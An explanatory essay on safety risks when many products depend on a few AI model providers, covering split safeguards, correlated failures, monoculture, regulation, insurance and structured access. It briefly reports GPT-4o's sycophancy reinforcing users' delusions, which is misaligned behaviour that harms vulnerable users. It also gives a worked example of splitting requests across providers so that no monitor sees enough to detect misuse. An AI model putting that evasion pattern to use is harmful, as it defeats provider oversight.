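# Dependence on a few AI model providers as a risk to safety

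## What it means to build a product on another company's model

Most companies that sell AI products rent the underlying model from another company. A few model providers, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train general-purpose AI models and sell access to them through an API (application programming interface), which lets a product send requests to a model and get answers back. Downstream developers are the companies and people whose products run on those models. A downstream developer can be a bank or one person with a weekend project, and doesn't need to own an AI chip.

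A large network of organisations lies behind products built on another company's model. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) started with 36 model providers, searched public documents from November 2022 onwards, and found about 9,700 organisations that supply, fund, regulate or compete with one another. Private deals often leave no public trace, so the real network is presumably denser. The paper defines an organisation as upstream of another if it provides inputs that make the other's AI work possible. Many organisations are both upstream and downstream. For example, a shop may rent its chat assistant from a software firm, which rents the model from a cloud company, which resells it for the provider.

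When a developer builds a product on another company's model, the provider runs some of the safeguards and the developer runs others. A safeguard is any measure that limits harmful behaviour by a model or harmful use of it, such as training, filters, monitoring, account checks or contract terms. The easiest way to find out which company runs which safeguards is to follow a single request through the system.

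### One request, from end to end

Suppose a small software firm sells a customer-service assistant to online shops. A shopper writes that a new lamp is sparking at the plug and asks how to fix it.

The firm's own software handles the message first. It might require the shopper to log in, limit the length of the message, or run the text through a moderation filter. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends all of these checks, and OpenAI offers a free moderation service, but the firm can skip them. The software then assembles the full request, which combines the shopper's words with details the shopper doesn't see: the firm's standing instructions (discuss only orders and products, send electrical faults to a human), the shop's returns policy, and the name of the model that should answer.

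The request reaches the provider with a key that identifies the firm's account. The provider can check that account but knows very little about the shopper. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, acknowledges that in API products the assistant cannot know whether there is an end user separate from the developer. The firm can give the provider more information about the shopper by attaching a safety identifier, a scrambled code that stays the same for each user.

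Classifiers, which come next, are automated systems that score text for signs of particular harms. Since GPT-5, OpenAI has sorted requests to its models by level of risk. Anthropic builds its classifiers from its own model, Claude, according to its *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025). If one flags a likely attempt to produce spam or malware, Anthropic can immediately add instructions to the prompt to steer the answer, and in a narrow set of cases it can stop the answer altogether. When Google's filters block a request, the firm that sent it gets an error code and no content, according to Google's *Safety settings*.

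The model then produces an answer, which depends mostly on training that finished long before the lamp was sold. OpenAI trains its models to rank instructions by where they come from. Its own fixed rules rank highest, followed by rules that only OpenAI can vary, then the developer's instructions, then the user's. At the bottom are defaults that context can override without an explicit instruction. So the firm can limit the assistant to lamps, and the shopper cannot undo that. Neither of them can switch off the fixed rules, which mostly concern catastrophic risks, direct physical harm and lawbreaking. OpenAI can also insert its own messages into the conversation, and developers may not know about them.

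OpenAI commits to giving ChatGPT users easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information. It encourages developers who use its API to do the same but, within the limits of its usage policies, does not require it. A shopper who asks a firm's assistant about a sparking lamp therefore relies partly on how well the firm wrote the assistant's instructions.

The provider may also check the output on the way back. OpenAI sometimes holds an answer while extra checks run, and if the answer fails them, no text appears. The firm can then apply its own checks or have an employee read the answer before the shopper sees it.

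Model providers may keep some of the data that a product sends and receives. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which can include prompts and answers, for up to 30 days. Anthropic introduced 30-day retention with its Claude Fable 5 model. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that sophisticated misuse can spread over many sessions and accounts, so a check that discards each exchange after looking at it will miss the pattern.

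The firm can lose its access because of what the provider finds this way. If the firm's traffic repeatedly scores as high-risk, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. If the high-risk traffic continues past a deadline, usually seven days, OpenAI cuts the whole organisation off from the model. Safety identifiers let OpenAI block one user instead, but they are optional. For its models with special cybersecurity safeguards, OpenAI warns that it may suspend an entire organisation's access over suspicious traffic if the firm doesn't use identifiers. A few people misusing the chat window on one shop's website could therefore cause every shop that uses the assistant to lose it.

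### What the developer can see, change and lose

The firm has very different powers over these layers, and leaving its provider would affect them differently. It could move to another provider or run an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and use without the maker's continuing permission.

| Safeguard | What the developer can do | After a move to another provider | With an open-weight model on its own machines |
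|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Read the published rules; adjust behaviour within them | The new provider's training takes its place | Stays in the model, though the developer can retrain it |
| Provider's filters | See some errors; adjust some settings | New categories, thresholds and defaults | Gone, unless the developer installs its own |
| Monitoring | Ask for an exemption from content logging | New rules on what the provider keeps | Gone, unless the developer does it |
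| Account checks | Send user identifiers; verify or appeal where the provider allows it | A new account with a new set of checks | Gone |
| Usage policy | Accept it or go elsewhere | A new contract | A licence, sometimes with an acceptable use policy |
| Developer's own instructions and checks | Write, change or drop them | Portable, but need new tests | Portable, but need new tests |

The safety filters that developers can adjust vary by provider, and a developer could be wrong to assume that they are all on by default. Google lets developers set thresholds for harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit material, dangerous content and attempts to bypass the filters. For Gemini 2.5 and later models, these filters are off unless the developer turns them on, because Google considers the model's own training sufficient for most uses. Developers cannot turn off protections against core harms,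 such as content that endangers children. Anthropic enables additional filters for API customers who ask, according to its *API Safeguards Tools*.

Safeguards also vary between customers of the same provider. Life-science developers can apply for a less restricted service through OpenAI's special access programme. Anthropic's *Safeguards* lists a verification programme for cybersecurity work and exceptions to the company's usage policy among its topics. With OpenAI's approval, a customer can also keep the content of its requests out of the monitoring logs, but it then becomes responsible for making sure that its users follow OpenAI's policies. OpenAI can withdraw this exemption for particular models and customers with written notice.

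The instructions in the last row of the table, such as "send electrical faults to a human", may work less reliably on another model. The firm can paste them into any model, but it tested them on only one, behind one set of filters. *I’m planning to launch a product using the Claude API*, Anthropic's help page for new customers, calls committed partners "a second line of defense". If the firm moves to an open-weight model, it loses most of the first line, the provider's own safeguards, and has to do that work itself.

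Documentation does little to replace a maker's oversight of how its model is used. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) argues that model cards, the information sheets published with a model, can pass on information but cannot set rules or settle who is responsible for what. Some makers add an acceptable use policy for that reason, but a maker that never receives users' requests cannot check them for violations.

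Even when a firm stays with the same provider, neither company has complete information about the risks. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), the companies that train models know the models' limitations and typical failures but not how customers will use them, while the companies that deploy them choose the setting in which harm occurs and are often smaller and less technically capable. In the lamp example, the provider may know how often its model gives bad electrical advice but not that anyone is asking this assistant for it, while the firm may know that customers are asking but not how often the advice is bad.

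### Direct, resold and routed access

Many companies buy access to a model through a cloud company instead of directly from its provider. Amazon Web Services resells Claude and other models through its Bedrock service, and Microsoft does the same through Foundry. The reseller is then another party that can filter, store or review prompts and responses.

The terms can change quickly. In June 2026, customers who wanted Claude Fable 5 on AWS's Bedrock had to accept a setting that sent their prompts and the model's outputs to Anthropic, which kept them for 30 days, with human review. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that with every earlier model on Bedrock, this data had stayed inside AWS. AWS now classes the setting as a legacy mode. Because some providers require human review as a condition of access, AWS also has a mode in which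 it does the review itself and the provider never sees the content.

Anthropic meanwhile designed a third arrangement with more than 100 large customers. Logs can stay in the customer's own cloud account, where Anthropic's automated systems scan them and send any flags to the customer's staff. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, customers eligible for the programme have no data retention on Bedrock until the end of 2026, and up to 30 days after that for automated checks. All these changes concerned who may look at the traffic, so a developer could have gone through them all without changing its instructions to the model.

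The model's physical location can also vary. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* lets customers choose between a version hosted on Microsoft's cloud and one hosted by Anthropic. Microsoft offers its own filters for models that it sells itself. These can inspect the user's message and the final answer and, for agents, what they send to outside tools and what the tools return.

Even a single company can filter content differently on two of its own services. On the Gemini API, Google's adjustable filters block content based on the probability that it is unsafe, regardless of how severe the harm would be. In Google's example, "The robot punched me" may score as more probably unsafe than "The robot slashed me up", though many readers would find the second sentence worse. Google's *Safety and content filters* explains that on its cloud platform, the default method for API requests considers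 both probability and severity. A developer who moves between the two services and keeps the same threshold setting may find that different answers get through.

A router adds another step by choosing which model handles each request. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (Afridi, Ullah and colleagues, 2026) describes GPT-5 as a system with a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that picks between them based on the type of conversation, its likely complexity, the tools it needs and what the user asks for. The paper concludes that routing, tools and safety tuning have become part of the effective system, which makes it harder to tell what a test of "the model" has tested. Requests can also pass through outside companies. Vercel, a web-hosting company, runs a gateway that developers can use to reach models such as OpenAI's, and it accepts safety identifiers along with the requests. A developer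 who uses a service like this has one more company to check when something is lost on the way.

A model's name does not guarantee that a product built on it will keep behaving the same way. OpenAI lists models under both plain names, such as gpt-6-astra, and dated names, such as gpt-5.5-2026-04-23. A dated name normally refers to one fixed snapshot of the model. A plain name can act as a pointer, which the provider can move to a newer version without any change to the developer's code. Even with a dated name, the classifiers and inserted messages around the snapshot can still change. OpenAI tells developers that its enforcement criteria may change with real-world usage or new releases. Google does not update the adjustable filters on its cloud platform for a model version that it has already released. This helps developers rely on their earlier safety tests, but it also means that a weak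 filter stays weak until the next version.

### Platform owners and complementors

Economists have studied a similar dependence for years, mostly in app stores and online marketplaces. In their terms, a platform owner is a company that controls a base on which others build or sell. A complementor is a firm whose product works on, or reaches buyers through, a platform it does not own. Platform entry occurs when the platform owner launches its own product in a market its complementors already serve.

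Apple and Spotify are a familiar case. Spotify had offered its music app in Apple's App Store for years when Apple launched Apple Music in 2015. From then on, Apple both set the store's rules and competed directly with Spotify.

The software firm with the lamp-shop assistant is a complementor in much the same way, and its model provider is the platform owner. If the provider began to sell its own customer-service assistant, that would be platform entry.

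The comparison is loose, mainly because Apple does not supply Spotify's music. If Apple had removed Spotify from its store, Spotify would have lost a route to its customers, but the songs would still have played on Android phones and laptops. The software firm, by contrast, gets its assistant's answers from the model provider. If the model gets worse or becomes unavailable, the assistant fails in every shop at once.

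Providers also run something like a store. OpenAI invites developers to extend ChatGPT with plugins, build shopping into it and advertise there. A single firm could rent its model from OpenAI, look for customers inside ChatGPT, and lose some of them to ChatGPT itself.

App stores also supervise products differently from model providers. Apple reviews an app before putting it on sale, whereas most of the provider's checks in the lamp example act on live traffic. A store owner does not ordinarily process what people type into someone else's app, while a model provider has to process every word to answer. Findings about app stores probably apply better to questions of competition than to questions about filters or outages.

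This dependence raises three questions about safety. Who controls the safeguards when they are split among the provider, the reseller and the developer? What happens to products and the people who rely on them when a provider fails, or changes or withdraws a model? Does depending on a provider give developers more reason to press it for better safeguards, or to look for ways around the existing ones?

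## The view that shared dependence makes failures larger

If a hundred shops use assistants built on the same model, a fault in that model reaches all hundred at once. The concern is correlated failure, in which products that would otherwise fail at different times and in different ways fail together because they share a cause. This concern does not assume that the big providers are careless.

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, says that a small number of models, mostly American and Chinese, underpin applications in healthcare, finance, education and other fields. A fault in one of these models can spread to everything built on it. It is hard to test a model in advance for every use customers will find, and fixing a model already in use disrupts the products that rely on it. A second provider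 is not always a reliable backup, because separately developed models seem to process information in similar ways and may share weaknesses.

Bengio and colleagues don't estimate how often this will happen or how much damage it will do. The first edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), found little research on predicting or mitigating single points of failure in AI.

Financial regulators have worked out the argument in more detail. In *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025), the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the financial system as a whole, describes several ways AI could spread trouble. If many banks use models with the same weakness, they may misjudge the same risks and misprice the same loans. If they rely on the same few suppliers and one fails, they may be unable to switch quickly to another. Trading firms with similar models may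 take similar positions and then sell at the same moment. All this can happen even when every firm manages its own risks well. A bank checks whether a supplier is safe enough for that bank, but it lacks the information to tell how many rivals chose the same one and has little incentive to find out. In November 2026 the committee warned that AI agents responding to similar information could amplify market swings, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

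Banks and insurers already depend heavily on AI that they don't build. In the regulators' latest survey, outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that UK financial firms consider most important, up from 35% in 2024 (Wraight, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, 2026). Only 24% of respondents reported deep knowledge of these systems, against 77% for systems built in-house. Only about 100 firms completed the whole survey, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report. The figures also cover every kind of outside AI, so they don't show how many banks rent from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

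### A hundred products and their suppliers

A small calculation shows what sharing a supplier does and doesn't change. It involves 100 products, each of which stops working when its supplier fails. Each supplier fails on 1% of days, independently of the others, and the number of suppliers varies.

| | 100 suppliers | Three suppliers | One supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of products down per day | 1 | 1 | 1 |
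| Days with at least one product down | 63% | 3% | 1% |
| Days with ten or more down | About 1 in 13 million | 3% | 1% |
| Days with 50 or more down | Practically never | 0.03% | 1% |
| Days with all 100 down | Practically never | 1 in a million | 1% |

With 100 suppliers, at least one product fails on most days, but usually only one or two do. The chance that exactly *k* products fail on a given day is C(100, *k*) × 0.01^*k* × 0.99^(100 − *k*), where C(100, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* products from 100. Summing this for *k* from 10 to 100 gives the chance that ten or more fail on the same day, which is about 0.00000008, or one such day in roughly 36,000 years.

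With three suppliers, the chance that at least one fails on a given day is 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%, so a third or more of the products stop working on about 11 days a year. With one supplier, failures happen on only between three and four days a year, but each one stops every product.

As the market becomes more concentrated, the average stays the same but the spread grows. The variance, the usual measure of spread, is 100² × 0.01 × 0.99 × *H* here, where *H* is the sum of the suppliers' squared market shares. This sum is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which competition authorities use to measure market concentration. It is 0.01 for 100 equal suppliers, about a third for three equal suppliers and 1 for a monopoly, so the variance is about 1, 33 and 99 respectively.

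The importance of this spread depends on how harm grows with the number of products that fail at once. If 100 broken products do exactly 100 times as much harm as one, concentration doesn't change the average harm. But when one shop's assistant goes down, the staff can answer the phone and customers can go to another shop, whereas if every bank's payment checks go down on the same morning, customers can't switch to a bank that works. If harm grows with the square of the number of products down, average daily harm is about 2 units with 100 suppliers, 34 with three and 100 with one. This faster growth is probably a better description of payment systems than of shop assistants, where harm is closer to proportional.

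The three-supplier column is the least reliable, because real suppliers aren't fully independent. Suppose one in ten failures has a cause that affects all three, such as an attack that works on every model. All 100 products would then fail together about once every three years, instead of once every 2,700 years. A modest overlap in the causes of failure therefore removes most of the protection that three suppliers seem to give against a total failure.

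### Would one well-run supplier fail less often?

The table gives every supplier the same failure rate, which probably understates how often the small ones fail. A large provider can pay for engineers on call overnight, spare data centres and a proper security team, which a hundred small firms probably couldn't each afford.

Suppose the single large supplier fails on only 0.1% of days, while the small ones still fail on 1%. Relying on the large supplier then reduces product outages from an average of one a day to one every ten days. Anyone who mainly wants to reduce total disruption should prefer it, but people who fear a simultaneous failure still have reason to worry, because all the products would go down together about once every three years.

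If harm grows with the square of the number of products down, the large supplier would need to be about 50 times as reliable as a small one to make up for its larger failures, failing once in about 14 years. To make failures of ten or more products as rare as they are with 100 suppliers, it would have to fail only once in 36,000 years, which no company can promise.

So the objection is strong where harm adds up but weak where it compounds. It also depends on the large supplier being reliable. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insuring AI agents, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) say that the major cloud companies have a proven record of withstanding shocks and keeping downtime low, but that model providers don't yet have one.

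They do name two things that should make failures smaller than those in the one-supplier column. Each provider runs several families of models, which fail in different ways, and most developers, they say, keep a backup ready with another provider. They cite no survey to support the claim about backups, and a backup also needs spare capacity. If one of three equal suppliers fails and its customers split evenly between the other two, each survivor suddenly has to handle 50% more traffic. Trout and colleagues want standard ways of rerouting requests so that one provider's failure doesn't overload the next and make it fail too.

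### When the failure is a flaw in safety training

An outage is in some ways easier to deal with than a flaw in the model's safety training, because everyone notices an outage. A flawed model might give dangerous electrical advice whenever a customer sounds rushed, or comply with requests it would normally refuse when they arrive in an odd format.

Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, calls the general problem silent degradation: the model keeps answering on time and in the expected format, but its answers are worse. In Shelby's example, a lender moves into a new group of customers whom its credit model judges badly. The model still scores every application promptly and passes every availability check. British resilience rules require financial firms to set a limit on the disruption each important service can tolerate, which firms usually express as a length of time. The lender never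 reaches that limit because the service never stops.

Such a flaw belongs to a version of the model and lasts until someone finds it and the provider fixes it, so "fails on 1% of days" is the wrong description. A one-day outage at a sole supplier amounts to 100 product-days, while a flaw that goes unnoticed for six months stays in all 100 products for about 180 days, or 18,000 product-days. The backup provider doesn't help during that time, because nobody switches away from a model that seems to be working.

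People can also search for a flaw deliberately, which they can't do with an ordinary outage. Someone who finds a prompt that defeats the safeguards in one product can try it on the other 99. The products would no longer have their shared protection against that prompt, though some developers' own filters may still block it.

There has been at least one mild case. In 2025 OpenAI deliberately made its GPT-4o model more agreeable, then withdrew the change about a week later because many users found the model so sycophantic that it reinforced some people's delusions. Trout and colleagues use this as an example of a change at one provider that reaches every product built on the model. The flaw was conspicuous, which presumably helps explain why OpenAI withdrew the change so quickly.

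They also argue that hidden flaws won't last very long, because companies rebuild much of the technology every few months. A weakness therefore has less time to go undiscovered than, say, a toxic building material. Attacks that would work on every company's models have so far appeared only as demonstrations, and none has caused a major loss. Separately trained models would have flaws too. If each of a hundred such models had a 1% chance of having a serious flaw at any given time, about one of them would have one, and a small maker might take longer to find it.

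### When a more accurate algorithm leaves everyone worse off

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed that sharing an algorithm can do harm even when nothing breaks. They studied algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, by analogy with a farm that grows a single crop. They proved that a group can make worse decisions overall after everyone adopts one algorithm, even if that algorithm is more accurate than the alternative for any one member of the group.

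An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Two firms each want to hire one person, and one applicant is far better than the rest. Each firm has a human reviewer who spots her 60% of the time, and the reviewers' mistakes are independent. An algorithm spots her 80% of the time but gives both firms the same answer. A coin toss decides which firm picks first.

If both firms use their reviewers, at least one reviewer spots her with probability 1 − 0.4², or 84%, so each firm has a 42% chance of hiring her. If both use the algorithm, it spots her with probability 80%, so each firm's chance falls to 40%. Both firms are worse off with the algorithm because when it misses her for the firm that picks first, it also misses her for the other, whereas a second reviewer would have given her another chance.

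Yet neither firm will go back to its reviewer. A firm that keeps its reviewer while its rival uses the algorithm hires her 60% of the time if it picks first and 12% if it picks second, an average of only 36%. A firm that adopts the algorithm while its rival doesn't hires her 56% of the time. Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, so both adopt it and end up worse off than if both had kept their reviewers.

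The example assumes that the firms compete for the same person, so if one hires her, the other can't. It also assumes that the reviewers make mistakes independently, while the algorithm makes the same mistakes at both firms. Finally, the algorithm has to be better than a reviewer, but not by too much. If it spotted her 90% of the time, both firms would gain from sharing it. Kleinberg and Raghavan's framework is more general. It covers decision-makers who choose among alternatives using noisy estimates of their quality, and they describe its assumptions as minimal. Still, they show only that sharing can reduce the quality of decisions, not how often it does.

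Later theory suggests that the damage may be limited. In the example, the chance of hiring the best applicant falls by only about a twentieth. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that the loss can be no more than modest where firms choose rationally whether to adopt the common technology. The paper also points out that a shared algorithm can make use of independent judgements. In its comparison, a shared algorithm that averaged all the firms' separate estimates did best, separate algorithms came close behind, and an ordinary shared algorithm was somewhat further back. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in its model of a hiring market and finds no grave risk there, but leaves the question open for other models.

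These results apply best to AI products that choose among people, as in hiring or lending. The lamp-shop assistant is different, because a good answer in one shop doesn't prevent a good answer in another. Losing an independent second judgment matters more widely, though. If one bank misjudges a borrower, the borrower can normally try another, but this helps less if both banks rent the same model. How much less depends on what data and instructions each bank adds.

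### Supervising shared suppliers

People who hold this view generally want regulators to supervise the shared supplier directly, as well as the firms that use it. Nikhil Rathi, who heads the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, gives the reason in International Adviser's *UK watchdogs to oversee tech providers operating in UK financial services*: "a single failure can reverberate across the financial system."

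The Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 lets the UK Treasury designate a company as a critical third party, a supplier whose failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and insurers, then jointly oversee that supplier. They can demand tests of disaster scenarios, incident reports, self-assessments and expert reviews, according to Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider*.

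The Treasury designated its first critical third parties in July 2026, choosing subsidiaries of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. On 17 November it added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is among the nine. In January a committee of MPs had urged the Treasury to designate critical AI and cloud providers. The committee welcomed the July list but said the government may need to consider specific AI firms as their use grows (Lewis Silkin, 2026, *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime*).

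Oversight of a designated company covers only the resilience of the services it provides to UK financial firms, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury*, and the firms remain responsible for their own suppliers. A bank may use Claude through Amazon, but Amazon's designation doesn't give regulators a say in how Anthropic trains Claude.

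The EU has a similar scheme under its Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025. European regulators published their first list of critical technology suppliers on 18 November 2025, according to Katten's *ESAs Publish List of Critical ICT Third Party Service Providers*. The list included the European cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

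Both schemes are much better suited to outages than to flaws in safety training. Shelby argues that regulators have built two sets of rules that barely overlap. The EU's AI Act and similar rules cover whether an AI system is safe and fair, while resilience rules cover whether a service can survive a disruption. A bank could satisfy the AI Act with an accurate, well-documented system and still have no way to carry on if its only model provider changed or withdrew the model. Shelby proposes that firms rate each AI system by how critical it is and how hard it would be to replace, rehearse working without it, and limit both how long it may be unavailable and how wrong its answers may become. Limits on wrong answers would help with silent flaws, if firms could measure wrongness reliably. None of this would reach hospitals or schools, since the British and European schemes for critical suppliers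 cover only finance.

### What insurers will and won't cover

Insurers call their version of the problem accumulation risk, the danger that one event will produce claims on many policies at once. Suppose an insurer sells 100 policies, each of which pays $1 million if the customer's supplier has a serious failure during the year. Each supplier has a 1% chance of such a failure. The average payout is $1 million a year however many suppliers there are. If the customers all have different, independent suppliers, $10 million in reserve is more than enough. If they all share one, the insurer needs $100 million for the one year in a hundred when everybody claims. Holding that much capital is expensive, so premiums have to rise even though the average loss hasn't.

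Trout and colleagues list other sources of accumulation besides model providers, including cloud companies, widely used software tools, court rulings that expand liability for many developers at once, and AI agents that set one another off. For now, insurers protect themselves bluntly, by excluding large outages at model providers and capping policies at tens of millions of dollars. The report recommends excluding failures at model providers until insurers have a good way to cover them. Its lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has an interest in a bigger market for AI insurance, so this caution probably deserves some weight.

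Under the exclusion, the software firm behind the lamp-shop assistant may be able to insure against its own mistakes, but not against the event that matters most here, a failure at its provider that hits all its rivals too. It is also hard to tell after an accident whether the firm or the provider was at fault. Dangerous advice about a sparking plug might come from the firm's instructions or from the model, and an insurer can't enforce the exclusion without good logs to show which.

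Many insurers carry the risk anyway. More than 90% of their exposure to AI agents is in older policies, such as cyber and professional liability cover, that were not priced to include it. They also don't know how much of this exposure is shared. Trout and colleagues put three providers' share of deployments above 80%, but also say that nobody systematically tracks what percentage of AI agents depend on the same three.

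The report estimates that catastrophes costing in the low tens of billions of dollars would strain private insurers but not overwhelm them. For larger catastrophes, most of the money would have to come from governments. The report cites the aftermath of the attacks of 11 September 2001 as a worrying precedent. The market for terrorism insurance collapsed, and major construction projects stalled until governments stepped in. If insurers reacted to an AI disaster in the same way, developers could lose their insurance even if their own provider's model had worked perfectly.

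## The view that fewer providers make safeguards easier to apply

Financial regulators worry when a hundred products share one model, but people whose main concern is safeguards see it as an advantage. If the model gives bad advice, the company that provides it can correct the problem in every product at once. That company can also watch for misuse across all the products, close accounts and, if necessary, withdraw the model. Nobody can do these things with a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

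### Structured access

The argument predates ChatGPT. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) argued that the debate about how much AI developers should publish was too narrow. A model is a file that people can copy, but it is also a tool. A company can let people use the tool in limited ways without giving them the file, an arrangement Shevlane called structured access.

Safeguarding an AI model requires two kinds of control. Use controls govern who may use the model and for what, either through its training or through procedures such as vetting customers. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from altering or copying the model to escape the use controls. A freely downloadable model has no modification and reproduction controls, so a user can retrain it until the use controls are gone.

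Shevlane's example of the problem is DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot whose developers worried about its offensive output. They published the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. Users then either couldn't generate text or found substitute code online and could generate any text the model was capable of producing. No partial release would have allowed only the good uses. Developers also can't take back what they have published, and the people who receive it can pass it on.

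A company that hosts its model has more ways to restrict how it is used. OpenAI classed uses of GPT-3, its main model at the time, as generally safe, forbidden or to be judged case by case, and could block customers who broke the rules. It didn't want developers to build open-ended chatbots on GPT-3, though a bot that answered only mathematics questions would probably have been acceptable. But a provider can loosen its rules as well as tighten them whenever it likes, and in November 2022 OpenAI released its own open-ended chatbot, ChatGPT.

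These arguments support hosting models but don't show that there should be few hosts, since fifty companies could each practise structured access. Shevlane even suggested a shared repository, run by a body that would decide who gets access to many developers' models. This would centralise the safeguards without centralising model development. The case for fewer providers also requires showing that safeguards work better, or that companies invest more in them, when there are few providers.

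### One repair for every product

Suppose a flaw affects 100 products and a fix has just become available. If one provider hosts the model and puts the fix in its filters, all 100 products get it that day. If each developer runs a separate copy of the model, each has to install the fix, and some will be slow. If a tenth of the remaining developers install it each week, 35 products still have the flaw after ten weeks, and about six do after half a year. The total exposure after the fix became available is 1,000 product-weeks, compared with almost none with the single provider.

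Most of this gain comes from providers hosting models for many products, rather than from there being few providers. If ten providers served ten products each and all had the same flaw, they would need ten repairs, compared with one for a single provider and a hundred if every product ran its own model. Some repairs also don't reach every product. A provider can change its filters for everyone, but a developer who has chosen a dated snapshot of a model keeps the weaknesses in that snapshot's training.

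A provider also has to know that something needs repair. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's second *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier, in the area of known chemical and biological weapons, that it had not noticed earlier. A similar gap in all 100 products in the example would add up to about 4,800 product-weeks, nearly five times the exposure from slow patching. Finding flaws quickly can therefore matter more than distributing repairs quickly. It's less obvious that having few providers helps with finding flaws, because one big provider sees more traffic but ten providers have ten teams looking for them.

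### Misuse spread over many accounts

The argument for having few providers is stronger for misuse spread across many accounts, which Anthropic keeps 30-day logs to detect.

Suppose someone splits a project into 20 requests, and an analyst who sees any five of them will recognise the project. A sole provider receives all 20. With three providers, at least one must receive seven or more, however the person divides them. With ten providers and requests sent at random, the chance that any provider receives at least five is only about 40%. A careful person would send two to each, so no provider would see the five needed to recognise the project.

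In this example, three providers detect misuse as well as one does, and ten do much worse. The numbers are invented, and in real logs the suspicious requests are scattered among millions of ordinary ones. Ten providers could also close the gap by sharing what they find, but they would have to give competitors their customers' data, or at least warnings about those customers. When people run an open-weight model on their own machines, there may be no shared log to search.

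### Holding a model back

A provider can also decide not to release a model. In November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), described the pause among other voluntary steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wrote that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in CyberScoop, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026).

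The release pause applied to models that Anthropic already had and customers presumably wanted. It was separate from Anthropic's decision to delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that the delay had more to do with protecting the model's weights and improving its alignment.

It's a good example of what structured access allows. A single decision by Anthropic kept the new models out of every product that would have used them, and the company didn't have to persuade any downstream developers. But Anthropic also chose the standard, judged that its classifiers fell short of it, and will judge when they have improved enough. Customers who find these decisions too strict or too lenient can't do much about them.

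### A government with few companies to call

If only a handful of companies make the strongest models, a government can test those models before release without a large inspectorate. An executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026 relies on this small number of developers. It tells officials to design a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order also calls for a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models cross the threshold after consulting other officials.

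Another firm, Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), notes that the testing may build on the work of CAISI, a federal centre that already had voluntary agreements with major developers to evaluate their models before release. So the order mostly extends an existing arrangement. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes a clause under which nothing in the relevant section authorises mandatory licensing, and Just Security argues that the administration couldn't lawfully have created a licensing scheme without statutory authority.

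Events soon made the word "voluntary" look doubtful. In the same month, the government banned foreigners from using Claude Fable 5 (Brennan Center, 2026). On 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first offer GPT-5.6 only to a limited group the government had vetted. According to the risk consultancy RANE (2026), OpenAI complied but objected to making such vetting a long-term norm. Officials reportedly finished the framework in early August but didn't publish it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls it voluntary "in name only".

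These events support the claim that a few providers are easy to instruct, but they are weaker evidence that the instructions make anyone safer. A government dealing with only a few companies can get them to comply through informal pressure, and then outsiders cannot examine the rules or tell whether officials apply them consistently. Also, the benchmark concerns cyber capabilities, so a model could pass it and still give dangerous medical advice. In June Amodei wanted the order to go further and require tests for biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research as well as cybersecurity, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

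At the end of September, six AI companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The group was small enough for the executives to sit around one table. The accord was again voluntary, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

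### Can outsiders check the safeguards?

Central safeguards help only if they are good, and a developer who rents a model has to trust the provider for much of that. The most useful outside evidence comes from METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examines Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models pursuing aims their makers didn't intend) was low as of July 2026.

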